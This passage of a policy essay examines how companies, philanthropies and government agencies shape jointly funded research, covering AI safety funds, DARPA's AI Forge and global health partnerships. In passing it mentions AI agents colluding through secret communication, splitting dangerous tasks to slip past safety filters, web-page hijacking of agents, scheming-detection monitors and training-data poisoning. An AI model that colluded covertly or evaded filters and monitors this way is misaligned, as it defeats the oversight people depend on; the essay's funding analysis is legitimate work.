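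Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so Resolution avoids the conflicts that come with company money. It hopes to raise more from a mix of sources later, and expects a lot of new philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If it accepts some of that money, its budget will again depend partly on the success of companies whose approach to safety it wants to improve on.

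## Safety funds that companies and foundations run themselves

Two of the Alignment Project's partners, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, joined another safety fund in June 2026, this one without a government host. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up with his wife Wendy, manages the applications. The other funders are Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Google.org (the company's charitable arm) and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation by AI systems. The fund offers up to $10 million and is open to researchers worldwide (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026).

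### Risks from groups of agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as buying supplies or negotiating a price. Most safety tests examine one model at a time. The funders worry that agents with different owners could each pass such tests and still cause harm together. For example, if someone splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces and gives each to a different agent, the agents' safety filters may not catch it. Agents could also develop secret ways of communicating and use them to collude.

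Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four areas of research. Some teams would build test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, where many agents can interact safely for long periods. Others would study how a group's abilities change as it grows, including whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly. Researchers could also test the systems that let agents prove their identity or earn a reputation, which are hard to design because anyone who controls an agent can copy it. Work on oversight could include "circuit breakers" for unstable networks of agents, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash.

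### Where the topics came from

The funders are more open about where their topics came from than NSF was in its joint programs. They credit three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. DeepMind's paper considers the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from a network of specialized agents instead of a single system. ARIA's paper argues that agents need a secure way to contract with each other without intermediaries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's paper describes failures that require more than one agent, such as collusion and conflict.

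All three papers influenced the agenda. Its questions about how abilities emerge in groups resemble DeepMind's concerns, and its questions about binding commitments resemble ARIA's. A company therefore helped to set the topic, and it has acknowledged this. The funders don't seem to have published who drafted the agenda or who asked for each of its exclusions.

Several of those exclusions suit Google, though each also has an ordinary explanation. The funders won't pay for work on the safety of individual agents, such as a study of how a malicious web page hijacks one company's agent. They say that some excluded topics already have other sources of support and that others fall outside the call's focus on groups of agents. As a result, most projects will study failures that are hard to blame on a single developer. However, the funders also want tools that trace a group's failure back to a particular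 agent, which could embarrass that agent's developer.

The funders also prefer research that strengthens existing infrastructure over attempts to replace it. Their example is A2A, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents. They argue that widely used protocols are hard to displace, which is plausible. But a company also benefits when researchers repair its protocol instead of designing a rival. Still, the funders, including Google, are fairly frank that such protocols tend to put usefulness ahead of security, and they invite researchers to look for the flaws.

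Proposals to reduce inequality in who can deploy capable agents are also out of scope, and so is purely conceptual or policy work. Research on "toy systems" is excluded too, such as simple game theory models that don't involve the most advanced AI agents under realistic conditions. Excluding toy systems should make the results more useful, but it makes the research more expensive because teams will probably have to pay developers for access to their models. Some of the grant money may go back to Google that way.

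The fund's "philanthropic fit" criterion limits what Google can get from it. Applicants have to show that companies are unlikely to solve the problem themselves because of a failure of markets, coordination or incentives. The fund excludes commercial product development for the same reason.

### Who chooses the projects and who pays

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, "the parties jointly supporting this funding call" will consider the applications. Google DeepMind is one of those parties, so it can apparently help choose projects. OpenAI promised to stay out of the selection when it joined the Alignment Project, but Google DeepMind seems to have made no such promise. The funders of the multi-agent call don't seem to have named their reviewers, published a conflict-of-interest rule, or said whether outside experts will assess the proposals.

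None of the funders appears to have published its share of the $10 million. Applicants can ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. The fund could support ten projects at $1 million each, or about 33 at $300,000 each.

The funders probably make separate awards rather than pool their money, with each choosing which projects to support. Schmidt Sciences limits overhead costs to 10%, but only for projects it funds itself. The funders also tell applicants that whichever "party or parties" pay for a project may add their own conditions.

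Separate budgets give researchers some protection. Suppose a professor proposes to test whether Google's shopping agents push up prices when they deal with other companies' agents. Google might not want to pay for the study, but it couldn't stop Schmidt Sciences or ARIA from paying. In a fund with one corporate sponsor, the professor would have no other funder to turn to. But Google could still read the proposal, and the other funders might hesitate to embarrass a partner they hope to work with again.

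Companies can't lead a project, but they can join one that a university or nonprofit leads. Unlike NSF's rules for Amazon and Open Philanthropy, the published rules don't mention the funders' own employees. A university team could apparently include a DeepMind researcher and then have DeepMind assess its proposal. The funders may have a private rule against this. They do refuse letters of support, which removes one way for a company to signal which applicants it favors.

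Schmidt Sciences has more generous intellectual property terms than NSF and Amazon did. It usually makes its awards as gifts and doesn't seek to own inventions, which stay with the researchers' institutions unless a grant agreement specifies otherwise. Google's terms could differ, and applicants can't check them in advance. The funders seem to have published no terms on whether or when researchers may release their findings.

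Schmidt Sciences has more influence over renewal. It funds projects longer than a year through a series of one-year gifts, and decides on each new gift after reviewing the team's progress "among other factors". It can pay for several years at once if a university needs the full sum before hiring a postdoctoral researcher. Annual decisions let a funder drop a failing project, but they also give researchers a reason to avoid displeasing the funder.

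### The state as a partner

ARIA already funds similar research on its own. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a program of nearly £50 million, roughly six times the size of the joint fund, for systems that let AI agents coordinate securely. ARIA accepts applications from companies as well as universities and reviews them each quarter. It is also paying for an "Arena", due to open in early 2027, where agents will compete while adversaries attack them.

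ARIA sets the terms of its own program. Its *Funded projects* page names each project with its leaders and their institutions, and states that the tools are "open-source by default", so outsiders can inspect and build on them. In the joint call, the funders only "welcome" research that produces open tools. When a public body joins someone else's fund, its own rules might not apply, even if it is paying for much the same research.

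It also becomes harder to tell who is accountable. ARIA has to answer for the public money it contributes, but it doesn't run the competition. An applicant who thinks the funders treated her unfairly has only one published contact, an email address at Schmidt Sciences. NSF has long had a procedure for reconsidering rejected proposals, and British courts can review whether a public body made a decision lawfully. By contrast, a private American foundation can generally give its money to whomever it likes.

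Involving a public body doesn't guarantee disclosure either. When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act, which requires most British public bodies to release documents on request. A journalist therefore can't use the act to get ARIA's correspondence about what Google asked for during the negotiations. The Alignment Project, which has a public host, shares some of these weaknesses, but a minister is at least responsible for the department that runs the competition.

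### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has no government partner. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association they had founded that year. Four philanthropic partners joined them: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (Schmidt Sciences in later lists), and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. The companies and philanthropic partners together committed over $10 million. The Forum does not seem to have published how much came from the companies.

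The companies had a political reason to set up the fund, because earlier in 2023 they had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment". The government could cite the fund as a kept promise, but it had no stated role in spending the money.

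The Forum had the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administer the fund to put some distance between the companies and the grants, but the companies still had a role. The advisory committee supporting Meridian was to include people from AI companies, along with independent experts and experienced grantmakers. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) adds that Meridian would draw on the member companies' "technical and operational expertise".

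The Forum had promised a call for proposals within a few months. Instead, the fund began in April 2024 by giving grants to "solicited grantees", researchers it had approached, to develop new ways to test the abilities and risks of advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* promised to make the results public and restricted funding to research on models already deployed.

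The restriction to deployed models is practical because outsiders can test them without special access. But it means that grantees will discover any serious danger only after the public has begun using the model. A government institute that tests models before release can at least warn the developer earlier.

Open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content followed in late 2024. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, chosen from over 100 proposals and sharing more than $5 million. It did not give individual amounts, but the average is at least $450,000. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to detect "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. The monitors do not look inside the model. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with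 and without AI tools. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm.

These projects are closer to the funders' products than anything described in the NSF and Amazon awards, so a fund run by companies doesn't necessarily avoid research on what those companies sell. One possible reason is that the four competitors would share the embarrassment if their models turned out to be dangerous. Another is that a finding that a model could help a skilled hacker is also, in a way, an advertisement for the model's capabilities. A study comparing the four companies' safety practices would be a harder test of the fund's independence, but judging by the titles, none of the listed projects is one.

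Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of the companies whose models the grantees examine, took over the fund. Applications for the second round had closed that January, so Meridian may have done much of the selection before it left. The Forum describes only "a rigorous review process" and hasn't said who made the final choice or whether the advisory committee still exists.

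### Speed and flexibility

People often expect private funds to move faster than governments. The record of these programs doesn't support that:

| Program | Host | Applications closed | Awards public | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | Government | May 2023 | By December 2023 | About 7 months at most |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Meridian, then the Forum | January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months |
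| Alignment Project, first round | Government | September 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months |
| Multi-agent call | Schmidt Sciences | August 2026 | Expected in autumn 2026 | Under 5 months if on schedule |

The AI Safety Fund was the slowest, although it had about an eighth as many applications as the Alignment Project. The comparison is rough, because the Forum said in December that the winners "have received" their money, and some may have started work well before the announcement. The change of administrator probably added to the delay. The fund had planned to name its first-round grantees in July 2024, but its list of them dates from November, according to a copy of the fund's page at Granted AI, a directory of grants.

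Private hosts also have their own paperwork. Before Schmidt Sciences can pay a university outside the United States, it must establish that the university counts as a charity under American law. It uses an outside service for this, and a new check can take up to 90 days.

Private funders have more freedom over whom they pay. The AI Safety Fund could pick its first grantees without a competition, and its second group of grantees includes a Canadian university and at least two companies, Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights. NSF's programs were more restrictive, but publicly hosted funds don't have to be. The Alignment Project, for example, was open to companies and foreign researchers.

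The AI Safety Fund can also change its plans without asking a legislature or issuing a new call. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the rest of the money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. This could quickly fund a researcher who has a good idea but no time for a long competition, though the companies' own association decides which bottlenecks are urgent.

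## AI Forge and the role of companies in a US government program

AI Forge is a US program that started in June 2026. Government officials decide which problems are urgent, but they drew up the list with AI companies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, runs the program with NSF and NIST's AI center. Universities compete for one-year projects on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone deliberately attacks it.

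No company seems to have put cash into AI Forge. Companies act as advisers and perhaps as suppliers, so the program is a useful test of how much a company can influence public research without being a donor.

NIST's center has changed its name since the launch and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the site that handles AI Forge applications. The Biden administration set up the center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The latest name probably follows President Trump's order that the government say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which CBS News reported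 in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

### Who wrote the fifteen challenges

The White House chose the three themes in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a program on them led by DARPA with NSF and NIST's center. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight "frontier" AI companies (developers of the most advanced models) and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants that lists five challenges under each theme. DARPA writes that the workshop's participants agreed on the challenges, and that the guide also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

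One challenge is to find out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, when the investigator can't look inside the model. Another is that an attacker can slip a few corrupted files into a model's training data and create a weakness that appears only in particular situations. DARPA also wants ways to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts.

Neither DARPA nor NSF seems to have named the eight companies. The program's manager, Matthew Marge, also gave only the number in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company helped define the challenge under which a university will study that company's model.

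The companies were worth consulting because they know a lot about where their models fail. The defense and intelligence officials were a counterweight to them that NSF's fairness program lacked. Their agencies may buy these systems, so they have a reason to want the weaknesses exposed. But if the workshop really worked by consensus, one company's objection might have been enough to remove a topic. DARPA's descriptions of the workshop don't mention any university researchers, who apparently saw the list only once it was finished.

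Benkler's complaint about framing applies here too, although the military has its own reasons for its framing. DARPA starts from the fact that AI is entering "warfighting functions" and asks how to make it dependable there. In the challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. A team could still find that such systems are too easy to corrupt for use in combat, but that finding would contradict its funder's premise.

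DARPA justifies spending public money by saying the challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff". This is plausible for some of the work, such as stopping an AI agent from leaking data between classification levels. It is less convincing for corrupted training data, which any company selling AI to banks has a reason to worry about. The funders of the multi-agent call made each applicant explain why companies wouldn't solve the problem themselves, whereas DARPA made that judgment for the whole program after consulting the companies.

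### How universities compete

DARPA began by asking each university for a single description of its expertise and facilities, in a request for information titled *AI Forge Program* (2026). At the University of Colorado Boulder, the research office gathered material from the faculty and wrote the response itself, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

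Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside sends the call to the universities that have joined the program's forum and passes their submissions to a Governing Council. The Council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, so the university's agreement is with Riverside, not with DARPA or NSF. After 12 months, the teams demonstrate their results to the Council.

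Each university may submit only one abstract, of up to five pages, on one challenge, so its administrators make the first selection by their own criteria. A university with many AI safety researchers gets the same single entry as one with few, although its staff can also join other universities' teams. The limit keeps the Council's workload manageable. GovSignals lists 129 institutions, so the Council would receive at most 129 abstracts, compared with more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project. But administrators with one entry may choose a well-known professor's solid plan over the "high-risk, high-reward" research DARPA wants.

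In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher". For the first cycle the organizers capped them at $1.5 million, including overhead, and do not seem to have explained the lower figure. $1.5 million is still a lot for one year of academic research. NSF's largest grants for safe learning systems were the same size but had to last four years.

Project leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval. Such precautions are common for military funders, but this one probably excludes many people who could lead such projects, because American computer science departments recruit heavily from abroad.

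Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, and need government approval to use an equivalent. Under Apache 2.0, contributors license any of their patents that their contributions would infringe, which the MIT and BSD licenses don't spell out. DARPA told universities that wouldn't share their intellectual property not to respond. These terms are fairer to the public than the ones Amazon got in the fairness program.

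### Whether companies help to choose

Companies don't appear to sit on the Governing Council. In Marge's chart of the program, DARPA leads the Council with NSF as co-lead. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and no companies. There seems to be no public list of the Council's individual members.

The companies have a separate Scientific Advisory Board. On the same chart, Marge groups "project selection" with "critical AI challenges" and "company liaisons". These are most likely the board's contributions, because only the companies could supply liaisons and because the chart lists project approval separately, which must be the Council's job. If that reading is right, the companies advise on which projects to fund and government officials decide. The companies' role would then be closer to that of Intel and Capital One in the AI Institutes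 call than to Amazon's. However, GovSignals doesn't mention the board when describing the selection steps.

The companies' advice could be very influential. The published steps don't include a panel of outside academics like those NSF normally uses, though GovSignals mentions a "technical review". If a company tells the Council that a project won't work on its model, the officials may find it hard to disagree. NSF announced the program in almost the same words as DARPA and didn't say whether its own merit review rules apply.

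Companies can also learn about the universities. DARPA warned the universities that it would show their responses to "national security representatives from frontier AI companies" once those companies joined the forum. The responses covered faculty, facilities and past work, so they should reveal much less than the full proposals Open Philanthropy could read at NSF. They would still help a company decide whom to hire, and Marge's chart includes a "talent pool", apparently as a benefit for companies. It is unclear whether companies also read the abstracts.

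A university may add an industry partner to its team if Riverside approves. The published answers to applicants' questions don't cover whether that partner could be a company on the advisory board. If so, the same company might help write a challenge, advise on the proposals and join a winning team.

### Who pays for computing and models

Applicants leave hardware and cloud costs out of the $1.5 million and estimate them separately, with no fixed ceiling. This helps universities, because a team could otherwise spend much of its budget on queries to a company's model. DARPA has promised researchers "frontier-scale compute and models", but there seems to be no public statement of who pays for them.

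At the launch, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) described a forum of universities, industry and government that would "fund, guide, and manage" the projects, which could mean companies would pay for part of the program. Marge's chart includes "frontier model credits" and "compute", probably as contributions from the companies. But a company could give the credits away, discount them or charge the government full price. If it charged full price, it would be an ordinary supplier that also had a say in the agenda.

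DARPA has clearly confirmed only one contribution by companies, their part in the January workshop. There is no public evidence that they have given cash, and no published value for any credits. Marge also talks of leveraging "$3T already spent", but AI companies spent that money for their own purposes. That spending is a good reason for researchers to use the companies' models, but it adds nothing to the program's budget.

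Officials have published such figures elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists what eleven companies pledged in October 2026 to a federal program that applies AI to science. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each. Companies may well value their credits at list price, which would overstate the cost to them, but outsiders can at least see what each company promised.

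DARPA tells companies that AI Forge offers a way to "expand national security credibility" and to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The second benefit could be worth far more than a few million dollars in credits. One of the program's 15 challenges is to develop benchmarks credible enough for officials to rely on when they certify a system for use, so a company that influences those benchmarks would help design the tests for its own product.

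### Influence without a donation

Most of the safeguards in NSF's earlier partnerships with companies applied because the companies were paying. An agency needs gift authority to keep a company's money, but it can take a company's advice without that authority. NSF also set its limits on Amazon and Intel in calls for proposals that those companies were helping to fund.

| Point of influence | NSF's rules for companies that paid | AI Forge |
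|---|---|---|
| Topic | NSF and the company agreed on it beforehand | Companies and officials reached consensus at a workshop |
| Access to applications | None for Amazon; Intel and Capital One could see those still under consideration after the panel | Companies may see universities' first responses; no public rule on abstracts |
| Choice of projects | No role for Amazon; Intel and Capital One could comment | Probably advice through a board |
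| Joining a team | Not in an Amazon role; Intel and Capital One not in a theme they funded | Industry partners allowed with Riverside's approval |
| Inventions and software | Free license to inventions for the company | Permissive license for everyone, possibly with early releases for companies |

Marge's chart includes "early software releases" next to the talent pool. An open license gives every company the same rights to a tool, but a company that gets the tool first can build it into a product before its rivals have seen it.

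The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires outside committees that advise US agencies to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. It might not cover the companies' board, because a nonprofit administers the forum and courts have not always applied the act to panels that contractors run. A cooperative research agreement would at least record what each company had agreed to contribute, but DARPA doesn't seem to have published one for AI Forge.

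If DARPA doesn't rely on companies for its budget, they can't threaten to withhold next year's donation, though they can still withdraw access to their models. DARPA could reduce the risk of undue company influence without a new law by publicly naming the companies on the board and barring each from advising on proposals that would test its own models.

### Waiting for the first awards

The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals, whose site then showed no active projects. No awards seem to have been announced since, so it's too early to tell whether the Council will fund research that embarrasses the companies.

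DARPA has already produced a second list, with nine challenges under four themes. The new theme, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The question of how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise has moved to this theme. GovSignals promised the next schedule for October 23.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, but each project lasts up to a year, so a team could be halfway through its work when DARPA removes its problem from the list. If DARPA consults the companies at each revision, they will have a chance to change the agenda twice a year.

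## Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and national health agencies

Most joint AI programs are too new to judge. Foundations and governments have shared the cost of health research for longer, and some of their programs have already ended or lost their donor's interest. Two prominent private donors are the Gates Foundation, which Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates set up with his then wife Melinda, and Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. Neither usually had a product under study, so their programs show how a large donor can affect a field even when it has nothing to sell.

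### Fourteen challenges from a thousand ideas

In January 2003 Bill Gates announced Grand Challenges in Global Health, a $200 million program to remove scientific obstacles to better health in poor countries. The Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the agency, hosted the program. Before inviting proposals, the organizers asked scientists what the obstacles were and received 1,048 suggestions from 75 countries.

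*Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003) describes how a board of 20 scientists and public health experts chose 14 challenges from those suggested. The board's executive committee first merged similar suggestions that had been well received. The full board then met for two days in August 2003, heard at least two members present each candidate, and agreed on the final list by consensus. The list included vaccines that need no refrigeration, a genetic method of disabling disease-carrying insects, and a staple crop with a full range of nutrients.

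Public officials had a large part in these decisions. The executive committee consisted of Harold Varmus, a former director of NIH; Elias Zerhouni, its director at the time; and Richard Klausner, who led global health at the Gates Foundation. The full board included two members from the Gates Foundation, three from NIH, Mexico's health minister, and the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Scientist's *Foundations and Research Decisions* includes a defense of the board that stresses how few of its members came from NIH, so some people may have worried more about NIH's influence than the donor's.

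The donor had more influence over what counted as a challenge. The Gates Foundation proposed the program on the assumption that science and technology could remove some of the obstacles to better health, so the board looked for specific technical breakthroughs. As Varmus and colleagues acknowledge, this excluded broad exploratory research and the building of laboratories in poor countries. This focus also favored infectious diseases, because scientists know what causes them and can more easily specify the obstacles to a vaccine or cure. The board discussed access to clean water at length, but none of the 14 challenges is about it.

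Researchers responded with more than 1,500 project ideas. Under the published plan, staff, board members and outside experts would screen the letters of intent, specially formed groups would review full applications, and the board would recommend winners to the Foundation for the NIH.

The program named 43 projects in June 2005. By then the Gates Foundation had raised its contribution to $450 million, according to Grand Challenges in Global Health's *Background on the Initiative and Research Projects*. Wellcome added $27.1 million and the Canadian government's health research agency $4.5 million, so the Gates Foundation was paying about 93% of the cost and the Canadian agency less than 1%. NIH isn't listed as a funder, so it seems to have contributed mainly its reputation and its senior scientists. The Gates Foundation also had a say in choosing the projects, unlike Open Philanthropy in NSF's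 program on safe learning systems. The Foundation for the NIH managed only $200 million of the Gates Foundation's money.

A scientist from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline sat on the board, and companies could win grants. TransForm Pharmaceuticals, for example, received a grant of up to $8.8 million to look for more stable vaccines with a screening technology it had developed.

### What became of the projects

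Most of the grants ran for five years. Doughton (2010), in *Gates Foundation scales back 'grand' plan for global health*, and Deccan Herald both reported on the projects as the money ran out:

| Project | Original grant | Progress by 2010 | What happened to the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine as an inhalable powder | $19.5 million | Reached its chief goal | Not renewed; an Indian manufacturer was to test it |
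| Childhood vaccines in heat-resistant spores | $5 million | Worked for tetanus | Ended before the team could add diphtheria and whooping cough |
| Drugs for latent tuberculosis | $20 million | Better understanding of the disease, no drug | Not renewed |
| Diagnostic laboratory on a card | $15.4 million | Prototype | Not renewed; a company took over the prototype |
| Blocking mosquitoes' sense of smell | $5 million | Cells that mimic a mosquito's antenna | Renewed for two years; Bayer also screened compounds |
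| Banana rich in vitamin A | $4 million | Ready for field trials | Another $4.5 million |
| More nutritious cassava | $7 million | Meeting its interim goals | Increased to $12 million |
| Bacteria that shorten mosquitoes' lives | $7 million | Approaching field trials | Continued, with help from the Australian government |

The measles project is the clearest example of how a donor's priorities can change. The researchers made the vaccine they had promised, but by then measles was no longer a high priority for the foundation. Steve Buchsbaum, a deputy director at the foundation, told Doughton that it made sense to step aside because a manufacturer might be willing to continue the work.

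The foundation's research on vaccines that need no refrigeration had a similar problem. The foundation had meanwhile helped spend billions of dollars distributing existing refrigerated vaccines. A clinic that needs a refrigerator for a dozen vaccines gains little if one more vaccine doesn't need refrigeration, so the distribution work made the research less useful.

Bill Gates estimated that up to two-thirds of the grants had not been renewed or might soon end without renewal. Some projects had failed, and for others someone else had found a better method. The foundation had never guaranteed further money, although many scientists assumed promising projects would receive it. Some scientists did well without the foundation. Rafi Ahmed of Emory University, who studies why immune cells become exhausted during long infections, had offers from two drug companies and NIH.

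The Gates Foundation moved toward grants of $100,000, partly because large commitments over several years had made it hard to change course. The smaller grants gave researchers less security. Paul Yager, whose team built the laboratory on a card, had by then shifted his whole research group to cheap diagnostics for poor countries. Another scientist asked Doughton what would happen if Bill Gates read a book on global warming and lost interest in health.

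Estimates of the program's success come largely from the foundation. At the start, Bill Gates expected no more than 20% of the projects to succeed. In 2010 Buchsbaum estimated that about a fifth were on a clear path to improving health, and the foundation gave the same figure on the program's tenth anniversary in 2014. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'* reported that the foundation had by then spent $1 billion, including the later small grants, and that no project had made a significant contribution to saving lives. Varmus, who had chaired the board, asked for a critical evaluation because "we don't know" whether the program had succeeded.

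The 2014 verdict may have been premature. Gates had said in 2010 that projects might need another ten years to save lives, and he admitted being naive about how long a product takes to get from a laboratory to a village clinic.

### H3Africa

NIH and Wellcome started Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) in 2010 to help African scientists lead research on how genes and environment affect disease on the continent. H3Africa's *Could Africa be the future for genomics research* (2023) puts the total cost at $176 million. The money went to African institutions and also paid for training, a computing network, and biorepositories, which store blood and other samples for later research.

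The two funders made separate awards but ran the program together. In the first round, in 2012, NIH committed $5 million a year for five years, and Wellcome committed at least $12 million over the same period, according to the article *H3Africa*. Wellcome later paid through an African intermediary. NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) and Wellcome shared oversight and scientific management (NHGRI, 2016).

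Funders stayed closely involved after making the awards. NIH lists them alongside the lead researchers as members of the steering committee, and they also joined the working groups that wrote the program's common rules on consent, data sharing and publication. NSF allowed Amazon much less contact in the fairness program. The risks were smaller here, though, because a charity and a health agency had no obvious reason to prefer one finding about African genomes to another.

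H3Africa had more visible scientific results than Grand Challenges at a similar age, although its aims were easier to meet. It supported more than 50 projects across 30 countries and produced over 700 papers. In 2020, researchers analyzed 426 African genomes and found 3 million previously unknown genetic variants. This work contributed to a commercial testing chip designed for African populations, because existing tools were based largely on DNA from other populations and served them poorly.

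The program's funding ended on schedule after about ten years. *The Value Proposition of Coordinated Population Cohorts Across Africa* reports that many of its cohorts, the groups of people whose health researchers were tracking, faced an uncertain future. Some found new funding, but many would stop collecting follow-up data. This loses part of the original investment, since a cohort becomes more valuable as its members age and some fall ill. To protect the existing genetic data, the organizers put it in a permanent European archive and moved the data access committee to a foundation in Africa.

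NIH expected other grants to fill much of the gap. The Fogarty International Center (2022), NIH's office for global health, anticipated that the work would be sustainable because H3Africa scientists were winning grants from NIH and other international funders. One source was a new NIH program on data science in Africa, for which NIH had announced nearly $75 million. Many researchers' plans therefore still depended on NIH, one of the agencies that had just stopped funding H3Africa.

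### The India Alliance

Wellcome and the Indian government's Department of Biotechnology set up the India Alliance in 2008–09 to fund biomedical researchers based in India. A separate legal entity, created with the Indian cabinet's approval, runs it. Both funders work through this entity, so they don't have to run parallel competitions the way NIH and Wellcome did.

The alliance mainly awards fellowships to scientists at different stages of their careers. Unlike the Grand Challenges board, its funders decide what kind of researcher to support more than which technical problem to solve, so a change in Wellcome's scientific interests is less likely to leave a fellow's work without a purpose.

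IMPRI's *DBT-Wellcome Trust Partnership/India Alliance* cites an evaluation showing 320 awards in the first ten years and about 7.9 billion rupees for fellowships and grants. Most of the praise for the alliance comes from its funders. When the government agreed to a second phase, Wellcome described the first ten years as successful, and the head of the Department of Biotechnology called the alliance "a benchmark for excellence in research". The renewal is somewhat better evidence of success, since both funders could have left.

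The alliance's third phase runs from 2025–26 to 2030–31 and will cost 15 billion rupees, very roughly $160 million. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Phase III of Biomedical Research Career Programme (BRCP)*, India will pay two-thirds and Wellcome one-third. The budget also covers existing awards until 2037–38, so a scientist who wins a fellowship in the phase's last year should be able to finish it even if the partners decide against a fourth phase.

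### Gene therapies for HIV and sickle cell disease

In October 2019, NIH and the Gates Foundation each planned to spend at least $100 million over four years on gene-based cures for HIV and sickle cell disease (Cohen, 2019, *NIH and Gates Foundation lay out ambitious plan to bring gene-based treatments*). Existing treatments of this kind usually require doctors to remove a patient's cells, alter them in a laboratory and put them back, which few hospitals in poor countries can do. The partners wanted treatments that alter cells inside the body, which might eventually be as simple to give as an injection.

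The funders chose the two diseases and the general method themselves. NIH (2019) said the partners would jointly pay to identify possible cures and test them in the laboratory and in early trials. They would decide how to fund late trials as candidates progressed, and each would continue its own research outside the partnership. Equal shares made this program more balanced than Grand Challenges, but the late trials, whose funding was not yet agreed, were probably the most expensive part.

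They aimed to start clinical trials in the United States and sub-Saharan Africa within seven to ten years, that is, between late 2026 and late 2029. The initial four years of funding should have run out well before then. It's too early to say whether the program has failed, but it depends on both partners still wanting to pay when costs rise.

### The partnerships in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to "foreign aid or assistance" to South Africa, and NIH put all its research awards involving South African institutions on hold. It didn't lift the hold until August 2026. AVAC (2026), an HIV prevention advocacy group, reports that NIH had decided the order didn't apply to NIH funding, because the law on foreign assistance doesn't govern it.

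The South African Medical Research Council raised R600 million (roughly $35 million) to rescue projects that had lost American funding. Spotlight's *SAMRC rolls out rescue grants* (2026) reports that about R115 million of this was spent in the first year, with the rest due over the following two. Universities often found money for salaries while the council paid for the research. This kept some work going, but a project that follows patients can't easily recover observations it missed during a gap.

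The hold showed the risk of H3Africa's former grantees relying on further NIH awards, since South African researchers who had moved to other NIH programs could lose that money as well. The HIV and sickle cell program was also at risk because its goal requires trials in Africa. Abboud (2025) reported in *Dedication, not defeat* that American cuts were threatening research on HIV vaccines and cures across the continent, though it's unclear how much they affected the joint program with the Gates Foundation.

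The India Alliance was in a much stronger position because neither of its funders is American, so changes at NIH did not affect its core budget. The Indian government launched the third phase in July 2026, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Govt launches Rs. 1,500 crore Biomedical Research Career Programme Phase-III* (2026), while South African institutions were still waiting for NIH to lift its hold.

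### How a donor can narrow a field

Critics of the Gates Foundation argued that a donor can decide what a whole field works on simply by being its largest source of money. To make this argument, they rarely needed to claim that the foundation had rigged a grant.

Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a professor of public health at the University of Toronto, made this case against Grand Challenges in a 2005 essay in *The Lancet*. As Alliance magazine recounts, the first call for ideas had excluded poverty, access to treatment and delivery systems. Birn thought the program rested on a "narrowly conceived understanding of health" as a product of technical inventions, separate from economics and politics.

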